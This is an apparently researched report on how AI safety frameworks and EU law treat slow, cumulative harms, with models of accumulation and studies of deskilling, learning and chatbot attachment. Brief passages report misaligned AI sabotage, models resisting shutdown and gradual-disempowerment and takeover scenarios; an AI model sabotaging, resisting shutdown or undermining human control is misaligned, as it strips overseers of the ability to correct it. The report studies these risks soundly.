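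The policy has "capability or usage" thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and for automated research. Usage matters mainly for misaligned systems, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Anthropic asks whether people rely heavily on a system and give it access to sensitive assets, because a system in that position could carry out sabotage. Heavy reliance can therefore trigger stronger safeguards, but only because of the sabotage risk. The policy has no threshold for reliance that gradually weakens people's own abilities.

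Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) deals with severe risks from the most capable models and leaves other risks to the company's general practices. Version 3.1, from 17 April, was the newest version listed on Google DeepMind's website in July. Google identifies the main paths by which a model could lead to severe harm and the minimum capabilities needed for each. In version 3.1 it added lower levels for "significant" risks, but not for manipulation.

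Harmful manipulation is the part of Google's framework closest to cumulative harm. Google added it in 2025, and Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes its description of models that could be misused to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors". Beliefs usually change over many conversations. But Google classes manipulation as misuse, so its scenarios involve someone who exploits the model on purpose. They don't cover an unintended slant spread over a billion ordinary answers.

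The companies also differ in when they reassess their models. Google retests a later version of a model if it has meaningful new capabilities that could undermine the earlier safety judgement. OpenAI's examples of changes that call for a new assessment include letting customers retrain a model, publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and adding significant new features, but not growth in the number of users. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months on all its publicly deployed models, whether or not they have changed. Regular reviews like this would suit slow harms well, but Anthropic's reports cover only catastrophic risks.

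### Small additions to a large risk

All three companies consider what competitors have already released. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous system without comparable protection, as long as doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and OpenAI remains more protective than the competitor. Google reasons that if other public models are similarly capable and have few protections, its own release probably adds little risk.

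This argument makes sense for a weapon recipe that anyone can already obtain. When harm is cumulative, though, each of the two hundred farms could make the same argument about the river.

Anthropic discusses this problem most directly. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. The current version drops that commitment because Anthropic believes that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and suggests that outside bodies should eventually judge developers' safety arguments. If the low added risk of Anthropic's own models is a major reason for a decision to go ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body,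 must approve the risk report. This reasoning is about catastrophes, but it applies at least as well to many small harms, since no single company can control their total.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to counting both time and scale. It puts special duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, regardless of how advanced their technology is. Unlike a growing chatbot in the AI Act's tiers, a service that grows past this threshold can take on these duties without any change in its design.

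Article 34 requires these services to assess each year the risks that come from their design, their algorithms or the way people use them. The risks fall into four groups: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to elections, public debate and public security; and harm to public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being, along with gender-based violence. Article 35 requires the services to take measures to reduce the risks they find.

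The risk assessment under the Digital Services Act must cover "actual or foreseeable" effects, so a company can't ignore a harm because it hasn't appeared yet. The preamble also mentions addictive behaviour caused by a platform's design. Addiction is a clear case of slow harm, since no single evening of scrolling causes it. Hacker and colleagues conclude that the Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better than the newer AI Act.

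In an early case, the European Commission opened proceedings in April 2024 over TikTok Lite, an app that gave users points for watching videos and inviting friends. It suspected that TikTok had launched the reward programme in France and Spain without first assessing risks such as addiction. TikTok agreed to withdraw the programme from the EU, and in August the Commission made that commitment binding. Because the case concerned a missing assessment, the Commission could act without waiting for evidence that users had become addicted.

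The company writes its own assessment, which is the weak point. The Act doesn't define systemic risk, and Hacker and colleagues worry that this invites strategic manoeuvring by interested parties. They also think the requirement that assessments be proportionate could become an excuse for laxity. No company has to look beyond its own service. If a fifteen-year-old spends an hour every evening on each of four platforms, each company assesses only the hour on its own platform, and nobody assesses how the four hours together affect the child's sleep.

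The table compares the schemes by what their own tests take into account.

| Scheme | What triggers duties | Does delay count? | Does scale count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act tiers | A banned practice, a regulated product or a listed use | For some bans; hardly at all in the high-risk test | Rarely, before a system is high-risk |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Training computation or a Commission decision | Yes, if the risk is specific to the most advanced models | Yes, for one model's reach |
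| EU Code of Practice | Providing a model with systemic risk | Not excluded, but speed adds weight | Reach adds weight |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Tested capability in three areas | Only if the harm can't be remedied | Total harm must be very large; number of users is no trigger |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, and California's law | The most advanced models | Possible after one event | Only within a single incident, for the numerical limits |
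| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Capability or usage | Only for catastrophic harm | Heavy reliance counts as a condition for sabotage |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework | Tested capability in four areas | Only for severe or significant harm | Large-scale manipulation counts, if someone misuses the model |
| Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly users in the EU | Yes, if foreseeable | Yes, within one service |

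## Working out how small or delayed effects add up

Even if one regulator examined all four of the teenager's platforms together, adding up the hours would only show how long the teenager spent scrolling. The effect on sleep depends on how the damage builds up. Each hour might reduce sleep by the same few minutes, the body might recover at weekends, or sleep might not suffer until the hours pass some limit. Each possibility requires a different calculation, but all three can produce nearly the same data in the first year.

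Five simple models cover most of the possibilities. The numbers are illustrative except where they come from a named source.

### Simple addition

The first model multiplies three numbers:

expected harm = uses × probability of harm per use × severity

Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) gives a medical example. If a chatbot gives wrong advice in 1% of consultations and the average liability claim costs $500,000, the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation, or $50 million a year for 10,000 consultations. This assumes that every wrong answer leads to a claim. If only one in a hundred did, the total would fall to $500,000. The chatbot's logs alone can't show how many wrong answers lead to claims.

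Adding up the harm from each use works when the harms happen separately, as with the benefits office's faulty summaries. This method assumes that the thousandth use is as risky as the first and that one person's use doesn't change another person's risk. An investigator can test the first assumption by comparing the harm per use among new and long-standing users. If the rate is the same, addition is probably adequate, but a rate that rises with experience means the effects are building up.

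Variation from year to year can also help show whether harms share a cause. If harms occur independently and average 100 a year, most years will bring between 80 and 120. Swings from 20 to 300 would suggest a common cause, such as a faulty update that reached every user at once.

### A stock that fills and drains

Some effects build up but also fade. A person who leaves all their writing to a chatbot may lose a little skill every month and recover some of it through occasional practice. The lost skill behaves like water in a bath with the tap running and the plug out. If the tap adds an amount *a* each month and a fraction *d* of the water drains away, then

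next stock = (1 − d) × stock + a.

With a = 1 and d = 0.02, the stock is 1 after the first month, 1.98 after the second and 2.94 after the third. It stops growing at a/d = 50, when the drain removes as much as the tap adds. It reaches half that level after about 34 months.

A one-year study would therefore find a stock of 10.8, about a fifth of the eventual level. Extending the first year's trend in a straight line would give a forecast of 108 after ten years, when the true figure would be 46.

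The quickest way to find out whether an effect builds up as a stock is to observe people who stop using the chatbot. If the effect fades by 2% a month (d = 0.02), 78% of it would remain after a year. If it all disappeared within a week, there would be no stock worth modelling. Researchers can also use the estimated rate of fading to calculate the ceiling long before anyone reaches it. They should choose at random who stops, because people who quit on their own may be the ones the chatbot harmed most.

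A latent harm needs a different calculation, because the effect doesn't appear until a fixed time has passed. If use doubles every year and the harm takes ten years to emerge, the cases doctors see today come from a year when use was about a thousandth of its present level. Researchers can recognise this pattern by grouping people by when they started. The harm should appear at the same interval after first use in each group, rather than in the same calendar year for everyone.

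### Thresholds

In the river from the first section, the fish were fine until the oxygen fell too low. A threshold model treats the damage as zero while the stock is below a limit and as severe above it.

Suppose the limit is 52. In the bath example the stock never gets past 50, so no damage occurs. If use rises by a fifth, so that a = 1.2, the ceiling becomes 60 and the stock crosses the limit in month 100. For more than eight years, the heavier use looks as harmless as the lighter use.

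Hospitals could face this problem if doctors gradually lose the ability to read scans without AI. A computer failure is a nuisance while enough doctors still have that skill, but it stops the hospital from treating patients once too few do.

Data from below the limit cannot show where the limit is. The best evidence would be several hospitals that adopted the tool earlier or used it more heavily, and that all coped well up to about the same level of use before deteriorating abruptly. Otherwise, investigators can measure the remaining skill directly, for example by testing how many doctors can still read a scan unaided. In many systems, slower recovery from small disturbances is another sign that a limit is near.

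### Shared failure

Suppose ten employers each reject half of all applicants. If they decide independently, the probability that all ten reject the same person is

0.5^10 = 1/1,024, or about 0.1%.

If 1,000 people apply to ten employers that each reject half of them independently, about one person will be rejected by all ten. If the employers all use one model with the same criteria, 500 people will be rejected by all ten. The employers send out 5,000 rejections either way, so an inspector who checked each employer's rejection rate would see no difference.

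Even a little sharing raises the proportion of applicants with ten rejections. If the employers follow a common verdict on one applicant in ten and judge the rest independently, that proportion is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.001, or about 5%, compared with 0.1% if they judge every applicant independently.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In their model, two firms take turns hiring, and each can use its own judgement or a more accurate shared algorithm. Under some conditions, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, but they would hire better people on average if both used their own judgement.

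In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) focused more on the applicants. They used "outcome homogenization" to describe the same people succeeding or failing everywhere. They also proposed that systems could produce this pattern without being identical, because sharing components such as training data would have some of the same effect.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, tested the idea on 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers. All the employers used pymetrics' models, which score applicants on how they play online games. The models rejected about 42% of applications. If those decisions had been independent, about 3% of people who applied to four posts would have been rejected for all four, and about 0.02% of those who applied to ten would have been rejected for all ten. The actual figures were 10% and 4%.

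A likely reason is that pymetrics reuses an applicant's results for 330 days, so someone who plays badly one afternoon carries the score into every application that year. But the 4% is only about 21 rejected applicants out of 522. The researchers also had no independent measure of ability, so they couldn't tell how many of those 21 any sensible employer would have rejected.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which other researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. Applicants were rejected by every firm they applied to about as often as they would be if the firms decided independently. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the experimenters made the applicants equally appealing, removing an ordinary reason for employers to agree.

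The researchers also had pymetrics score 939 applicants with 495 of its models. Every applicant received at least 52 recommendations, so no one was rejected by every model. But people don't apply for every kind of job. When the simulation limited applicants to a more realistic range of jobs, they had to apply for 25 before fewer than 0.1% were rejected from all of them, compared with 10 if the rejections had been independent.

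Hedden and Raghavan (2026) have since argued, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, that critics make too much of monoculture. They point out that if 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without, however many algorithms the employers use. If all the employers share one ranking, the runner-up for the first job simply gets the second. The ten-employer example gives a different answer because its employers accept everyone above a fixed score, and on that assumption using several algorithms would create more jobs. Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that employers who all use a single algorithm will tend to hire worse candidates than employers who use different, equally accurate ones, because several independent judgements contain more information than one.

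Their argument about exclusion is convincing for jobs, because the number of openings is fixed and when one person misses out, another is hired. Many harms don't involve a fixed total. If every chatbot gives the same over-optimistic pension advice, nobody else gets a better pension as a result.

To show that shared failure is the right model, investigators need linked records of how the same people fared with several employers or providers. They can multiply the separate failure rates and compare the result with the proportion of people who failed everywhere. They also need an independent check on who should have succeeded, because employers will also agree when they all judge correctly.

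### Different models, same mistakes

Models from different AI companies often make the same mistakes, so competition between the companies protects people from shared failure less than it would if their mistakes differed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. The mistakes of more accurate models overlapped more, even when the models came from different companies.

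Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. All the firms had the same job description, so some of the agreement between their rankings was reasonable.

Taking the majority answer from several models doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time and often outvoted the others.

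A standard formula converts this overlap into a number of independent opinions. If *n* answers have errors with an average correlation of *r*, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different small models on estimation questions. Thirty answers are then worth about 1.65 independent ones, and even a million would be worth less than 1.7. For forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77, against 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The three models together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1.

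Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often all the models fail at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%), about two and a half times the rate predicted by a standard calculation from the pairwise correlations. Seventeen is a small number, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model look wrong. But Chen proves that two groups of models can have identical pairwise correlations and still differ in how often all their models fail together, so investigators have to count those failures directly.

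All these tests use questions with answers that researchers can check. Based on the results, switching chatbots probably gives little protection against errors the models share, but the tests can't show how much the models share the same leanings in their advice on friendship or careers.

### Feedback

Feedback occurs when a system's outputs become its later inputs. This could happen with hiring software. For each job, pymetrics trains a model on at least 50 of the employer's current staff in that role. If the employer later retrained the model on people the model had helped select, a slight preference in the first version would affect the examples used to train the second.

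The equation for the bath also describes feedback. Let *g* be the factor by which the existing effect carries over into the next round:

next effect = g × effect + a

In the bath, g was 0.98. If g is 1, nothing fades and the effects add up. If g is above 1, the existing effect grows each round even if nothing is added. The table shows what happens when a = 1, a round lasts a month and the effect starts at zero.

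| Carry-over factor (g) | After 1 year | After 10 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 10.8 | 46 | Settles at 50 |
| 0.99 | 11.4 | 70 | Settles at 100 |
| 1 | 12 | 120 | Grows steadily |
| 1.02 | 13.4 | 488 | Grows faster and faster |

After one year, the smallest and largest effects differ by less than three units, a difference that an ordinary survey could easily miss. After ten years, the largest effect is more than ten times the smallest.

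Waiting for the curves to separate would allow the harm to happen, so it is better to test for feedback by deliberately breaking the loop. A provider could retrain one copy of a model on records the system has influenced and another on records it hasn't. If the gap between the copies grows with each round, and grows faster as it gets larger, the effect is feeding back on itself. If the gap levels off, the effect is a draining stock.

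Regulation can create feedback too. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) argues that risk tiers treat risk as a fixed property of a system, but that companies respond to the tiers by splitting or relabelling their products, so harm can move elsewhere instead of disappearing. The European Commission's draft rule against dividing a recruitment tool into harmless-looking modules suggests that regulators expect some of this. Paz recommends simulating a rule before adopting it, mainly to discover unintended reactions. Simulation would help most where someone had already measured how strongly companies react, since a guessed value of g could produce any row of the table.

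### Accumulation on the scale of a society

Some researchers think processes like these could lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential to thrive. In the usual scenario, a superintelligent AI suddenly seizes control. Kasirzadeh calls this the "decisive" type and proposes an "accumulative" alternative, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse.

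The process begins with separate disruptions, such as faulty software or a wave of convincing fakes. They spread through the links between the economy, politics and the military, and they make each other worse. Society gradually loses its ability to correct itself, and beyond a critical point a further shock causes it to collapse. The simple models would represent this as a stock of fragility with feedback and a threshold.

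Kasirzadeh illustrates it with a scenario set in 2040. Fakes have made public debate almost impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

The scenario doesn't isolate the effect of accumulation very well. The hypothesis is that a modest shock could destroy a weakened society, but simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster for a healthy one too.

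One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic shows how fast trouble can spread, but economies and supply chains largely recovered from it, and the hypothesis depends on a collapse without recovery.

Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting effects. Kasirzadeh proposes monitoring each sector, sharing the data and using simulations to refine the hypothesis, but leaves it to future research to locate the thresholds and choose the warning signs. One useful test would be whether societies take longer to recover from comparable shocks, such as large computer outages, as they come to depend more on AI. Steady or shorter recovery times would be evidence against the idea that fragility is accumulating.

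Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a decline that needs no final shock. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to do so.
2. People keep these systems in line partly through deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems need human work and thought to function.
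3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to others. Companies that profit from replacing workers, for example, can use the money to influence policy.
6. If all the systems drift in this way, people lose the power to command resources or affect outcomes, and eventually perhaps the means to survive.

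This can happen without any AI seeking power. A firm that insists on human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't, and a government that gets its taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Expectations can speed up the process. If people expect AI to take over an occupation, fewer of them train for it, which increases the need for AI to do the work.

Later papers try to make parts of this argument more precise. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes that institutions remove human judgement because they see it as an expensive bottleneck, so people keep their votes while the real decisions are made elsewhere. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models the central loop mathematically, treating a person's reliance on AI advice as a quantity that changes over time. *Who's in Charge?*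 (2026) looks for signs of disempowerment in real chatbot use, but notes that the gradual scenario is more permanent and pervasive than anything in a single conversation.

How much the economy still depends on people is a better test of the argument than economic growth, because Kulveit and colleagues expect that people could get richer while losing influence. In the United States, they report, about 60% of economic output has gone to paying for labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. A lasting fall in both shares would fit the prediction if governments also responded less to voters as voters' income from wages shrank. A fall in labour's share alone would not be enough, since people could still own the machines or receive the profits through the state.

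### Would people push back?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues leave out much of what societies do when technology threatens them. According to Jedlička, both include only feedback that reinforces the risk, treat the public as largely passive, and assume that AI will spread in much the same way everywhere, although the United States, the EU and China have very different institutions. Jedlička expects organised resistance and serious conflict, citing the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and recent campaigns by unions in the creative industries.

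Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a break in social life that the expectation of superhuman AI could cause before any such AI exists. A prediction of disempowerment could then turn out wrong because it alarmed enough people to prevent it.

Neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and colleagues appear to have replied in print yet, but their original papers address part of the criticism. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries and refers to a point where balancing feedback "can no longer contain" the escalation. Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice the problem and stop it. They answer that the economic, political and cultural pressures reinforce one another, so a society that tries to use one system to correct another may find both working against it.

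The remaining disagreement is whether resistance lowers g in the feedback equation enough to bring it below 1. The historical evidence gives Jedlička only limited support, since the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived, and Jedlička accepts that suppressing a revolt can strengthen the existing order. The paper also offers no systematic way to predict which societies would resist successfully.

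What happens to existing protections may give some early evidence of whether resistance to AI can last. If the rules on AI that writers' unions have fought for survive as the technology improves, and other professions win similar ones, resistance is having a lasting effect. If studios without such rules take the work and the protections lapse, the outcome will be closer to what Kulveit and colleagues predict, where those who resist AI lose out to those who don't.

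## Weighing the evidence that AI use causes slow harm

The models of accumulation need numbers, such as how fast an unused skill fades, and only studies of people who use AI can supply them. Researchers have published many such studies on skills, companionship, writing and jobs, and the results conflict. Four questions help to decide how much weight a study can bear:

1. How long did it run, compared with the time the harm would take to appear?
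2. Did the researchers measure people before they started using AI?
3. Was there a similar group that didn't use it?
4. Is the outcome itself a harm, or only a sign that one may follow?

In the bath example, the effect after one month was a fiftieth of its eventual level, so a four-week trial could easily find nothing while a serious harm was under way. Without a baseline, researchers can't tell whether heavy users changed or were different from the start. A comparison group helps researchers avoid blaming AI for changes that would have happened anyway, such as students getting older or moods varying with the season.

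Most researchers measure signs of harm, which appear sooner and in more people than the harm itself. A doctor who overlooks a growth in the bowel may not have hurt anyone yet, but more overlooked growths today could mean more cancers in ten years.

### Doctors working without their AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera and remove adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that installed adenoma-detecting software at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. Nineteen experienced doctors performed 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the installation and 648 without the software in the three months after. The share in which they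 found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Its size is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The study has a baseline, but it covers only a few months and has no comparison group of clinics without the software. The missing comparison group matters because Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022. The clinics used the free capacity to take patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between two periods of about the same length. The waiting-list patients may differ from earlier ones in ways that age and sex don't capture, and busier doctors may look less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they couldn't check whether the doctors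 were hurrying. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds seasonal variation to the possible explanations.

The fall was also uneven. Among the five women in the group, the detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. Among the fourteen men, it fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be due to chance. The clinics with the highest rates at the start lost the most. Some of that may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

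On the fourth question, a lower detection rate is only a sign of harm, though a good one, because doctors with higher rates have fewer patients who later develop bowel cancer. But the doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination after the change as before it, and found cancer in eight patients after it and six before.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no loss of skill among 13 doctors in Norway, who performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it and after they stopped. The researchers measured the share of examinations that revealed a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. Among the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Some of the less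 experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, and once the researchers allowed for which doctor did each examination, the group's rate after stopping hardly differed from its rate before.

Both results could be right, because the Polish doctors were working with and without the software in the same weeks, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors may only have become less attentive on days without the software, an effect that might fade soon after they stopped using it.

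The Norwegian study could also have missed a real loss. For the experienced doctors, its 95% confidence interval allows for a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were on average 17 months further into the study in the last phase than in the first, and the extra practice could have hidden some damage. The measure also excludes polyps under 5 millimetres. If the Polish doctors were mainly missing small adenomas, which would fit their steady count of advanced ones, a similar decline in Norway would hardly have shown up in the results.

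Other studies are mildly reassuring. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) summarises a three-year Japanese study of 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies, some with the software and some without. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving when working unaided, and the others showed no significant change. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with the software later did better without it, but they compared only six people.

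Evidence on cancer itself points towards benefit. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news service, reported a conference paper by Butt and colleagues in which cancers appeared between 6 and 36 months after a colonoscopy in 0.11% of patients in the AI era and 0.21% in an earlier group. That is a difference of one patient in a thousand. But other things may have improved between the two periods, and the figures don't separate examinations with the software from those without it. According to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, no randomised trial has yet shown that the software reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

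The software is a medical device, and the AI Act will put most AI of this kind in the high-risk tier once the postponed duties start. That classification alone won't reveal whether doctors are losing skill, because device makers test how well doctors perform with the software on, and the harm, if it exists, happens when it is off.

The harm could appear as a benefit in a trial. Doctors in Poland found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before the AI software was introduced. Afterwards, they found them in 25.3% of examinations with the software and 22.4% without it. Comparing only the later figures would suggest that the software improved detection by about three percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some randomised trials overstate the software's value in this way, because the doctors in the unassisted group had already come to rely on it.

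### Learning with AI help

In most experiments on learning, people learn less when AI does the work for them. Results differ on how often that happens when people are free to choose.

Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes a randomised trial of 52 mostly junior programmers using a Python library that was new to them. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz a few minutes later, compared with 67% for those who coded by hand. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished about two minutes faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. Programmers who asked the assistant only conceptual questions scored well, and those who had it do the coding scored under 40%, but these subgroups had only two to seven people each.

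*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports similar effects after only 10 to 15 minutes of AI use, in three experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, people solved fraction problems with or without GPT-5, then everyone got three more problems with no help. Those who had started with GPT-5 solved 57% of these three, compared with 74% for the others, and skipped almost twice as many.

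Part of that gap came from a flaw in the design. Liu and colleagues tried to exclude people who couldn't do basic fractions, but the AI helped some weak participants pass the check. When they repeated the experiment with an unaided test at the start, the gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. Most of the damage was among the 61% who said they mainly used the AI to get answers. People who asked for hints did about as well as those who never had the AI.

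*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports the opposite result for 211 American undergraduates. The students had 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Those allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test straight afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later. The few who let the AI write for them had better essays that day, but that advantage was gone a week later.

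Differences in set-up probably explain much of the disagreement. Contractor and Reyes gave both groups the same amount of time and tied the students' payment to their performance, so there was little to gain from finishing early. Liu and colleagues told participants that wrong answers carried no penalty, and Anthropic encouraged the programmers in its study to work as fast as they could. Ordinary homework combines both kinds of incentive, since students want good grades but also want to finish early.

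In *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues studied students outside the laboratory, using ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require manipulating a graph on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT came out, college students' time on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. Ten-year-olds showed no change. In placement tests, students also sped up on word problems, but only when unsupervised.

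The researchers then looked at supervised tests of whether students remembered earlier material. Relative to graph problems, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25%. That would lower a 60% chance of a correct answer to about 53%. The confidence interval is wide, from a 2% fall in the odds to a 44% fall.

This is the strongest evidence so far of a slow harm from everyday AI use, since it covers years, has a baseline and compares two kinds of problem over the same period. Its weakness is that nobody observed the students using AI. Falling reading ability after the pandemic could also have made word problems harder without affecting graphs. Rismanchian and colleagues answer that scores on unsupervised tests rose sharply over the same period, which only AI use seems to explain. That is convincing evidence that students use AI when they can, but it doesn't rule out a separate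 decline in reading. The true effect could also be larger than the estimate, because chatbots can now read screenshots of graphs and students may be using AI on the comparison problems too.

An AI tutor that responds with hints and questions instead of answers seems to do no harm, though children may ignore it. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, in which randomly chosen year groups practised mathematics with Khanmigo, a tutor of this kind. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what the same practice software achieves without AI. The median pupil messaged the tutor in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

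The table applies the four questions to these studies.

| Study | Length | Baseline | Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One session | Nobody knew the library | Programmers without AI | Quiz minutes later |
| Liu and colleagues | 10–15 minutes | Test at the start, from the second experiment | People without AI | Unaided problems straight afterwards |
| Contractor and Reyes | 35 minutes | Test at the start | Students without AI | Unaided tests, up to a week later |
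| Oreopoulos and Low | Two school years | Earlier school tests | Other year groups | School mathematics tests |
| Rismanchian and colleagues | Ten years for study time, about five for memory | Yes | Problems that are hard to paste into a chatbot | Supervised test of earlier material |

Results can also mislead when a study includes only people who passed a selection. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, studied the online practice records of competitive programmers. Among newcomers who reached the ICPC, a student contest that bans AI, those whose practice had shifted towards an AI-assisted pattern tended to perform better without AI. Yao attributes this to the qualifying rounds, which admit people who use AI to practise better and exclude those who let it replace practice. A study of only those who qualified would suggest that AI builds skill, because it would leave out the second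 group.

General chatbots and coding assistants are minimal-risk systems, so none of this triggers duties under the AI Act's tiers. A tutoring system could be high-risk if its provider intends it to evaluate what pupils have learned, since Annex III covers that use. Oddly, a tutor that withholds answers might then be subject to the full set of duties, while a chatbot that writes the pupil's essay would be subject to almost none.

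### Attachment to chatbots

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial of chatbots' emotional effects, run by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation.

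By the end of the study, participants were slightly less lonely on average, but also spent slightly less time with other people. Fang and colleagues point out that the study had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

The finding that attracted most concern was that people who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. Although the trial was randomised, this comparison was not, because participants chose how long to talk. The researchers adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which helps but can't rule out that, for example, a breakup in the second week made someone both lonelier and more talkative. According to OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the two preregistered questions concerned the type of voice and the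 type of conversation, not the amount of use. The researchers first measured dependence after a week of chatting, so the baseline already included any attachment formed in the first few days.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a proper comparison. The researchers, from Oxford University and the UK AI Security Institute, recruited 2,028 British adults who talked to an AI model every weekday for four weeks, and 1,506 others who talked to one just once. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make versions ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking, and assigned these to participants at random.

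The warm versions were 11 points more engaging at first on a 100-point scale, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth conversation. Attachment grew, however. People with warm versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on average over the month, and the sadness grew from week to week, with much of the growth in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access. After four weeks, Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health.

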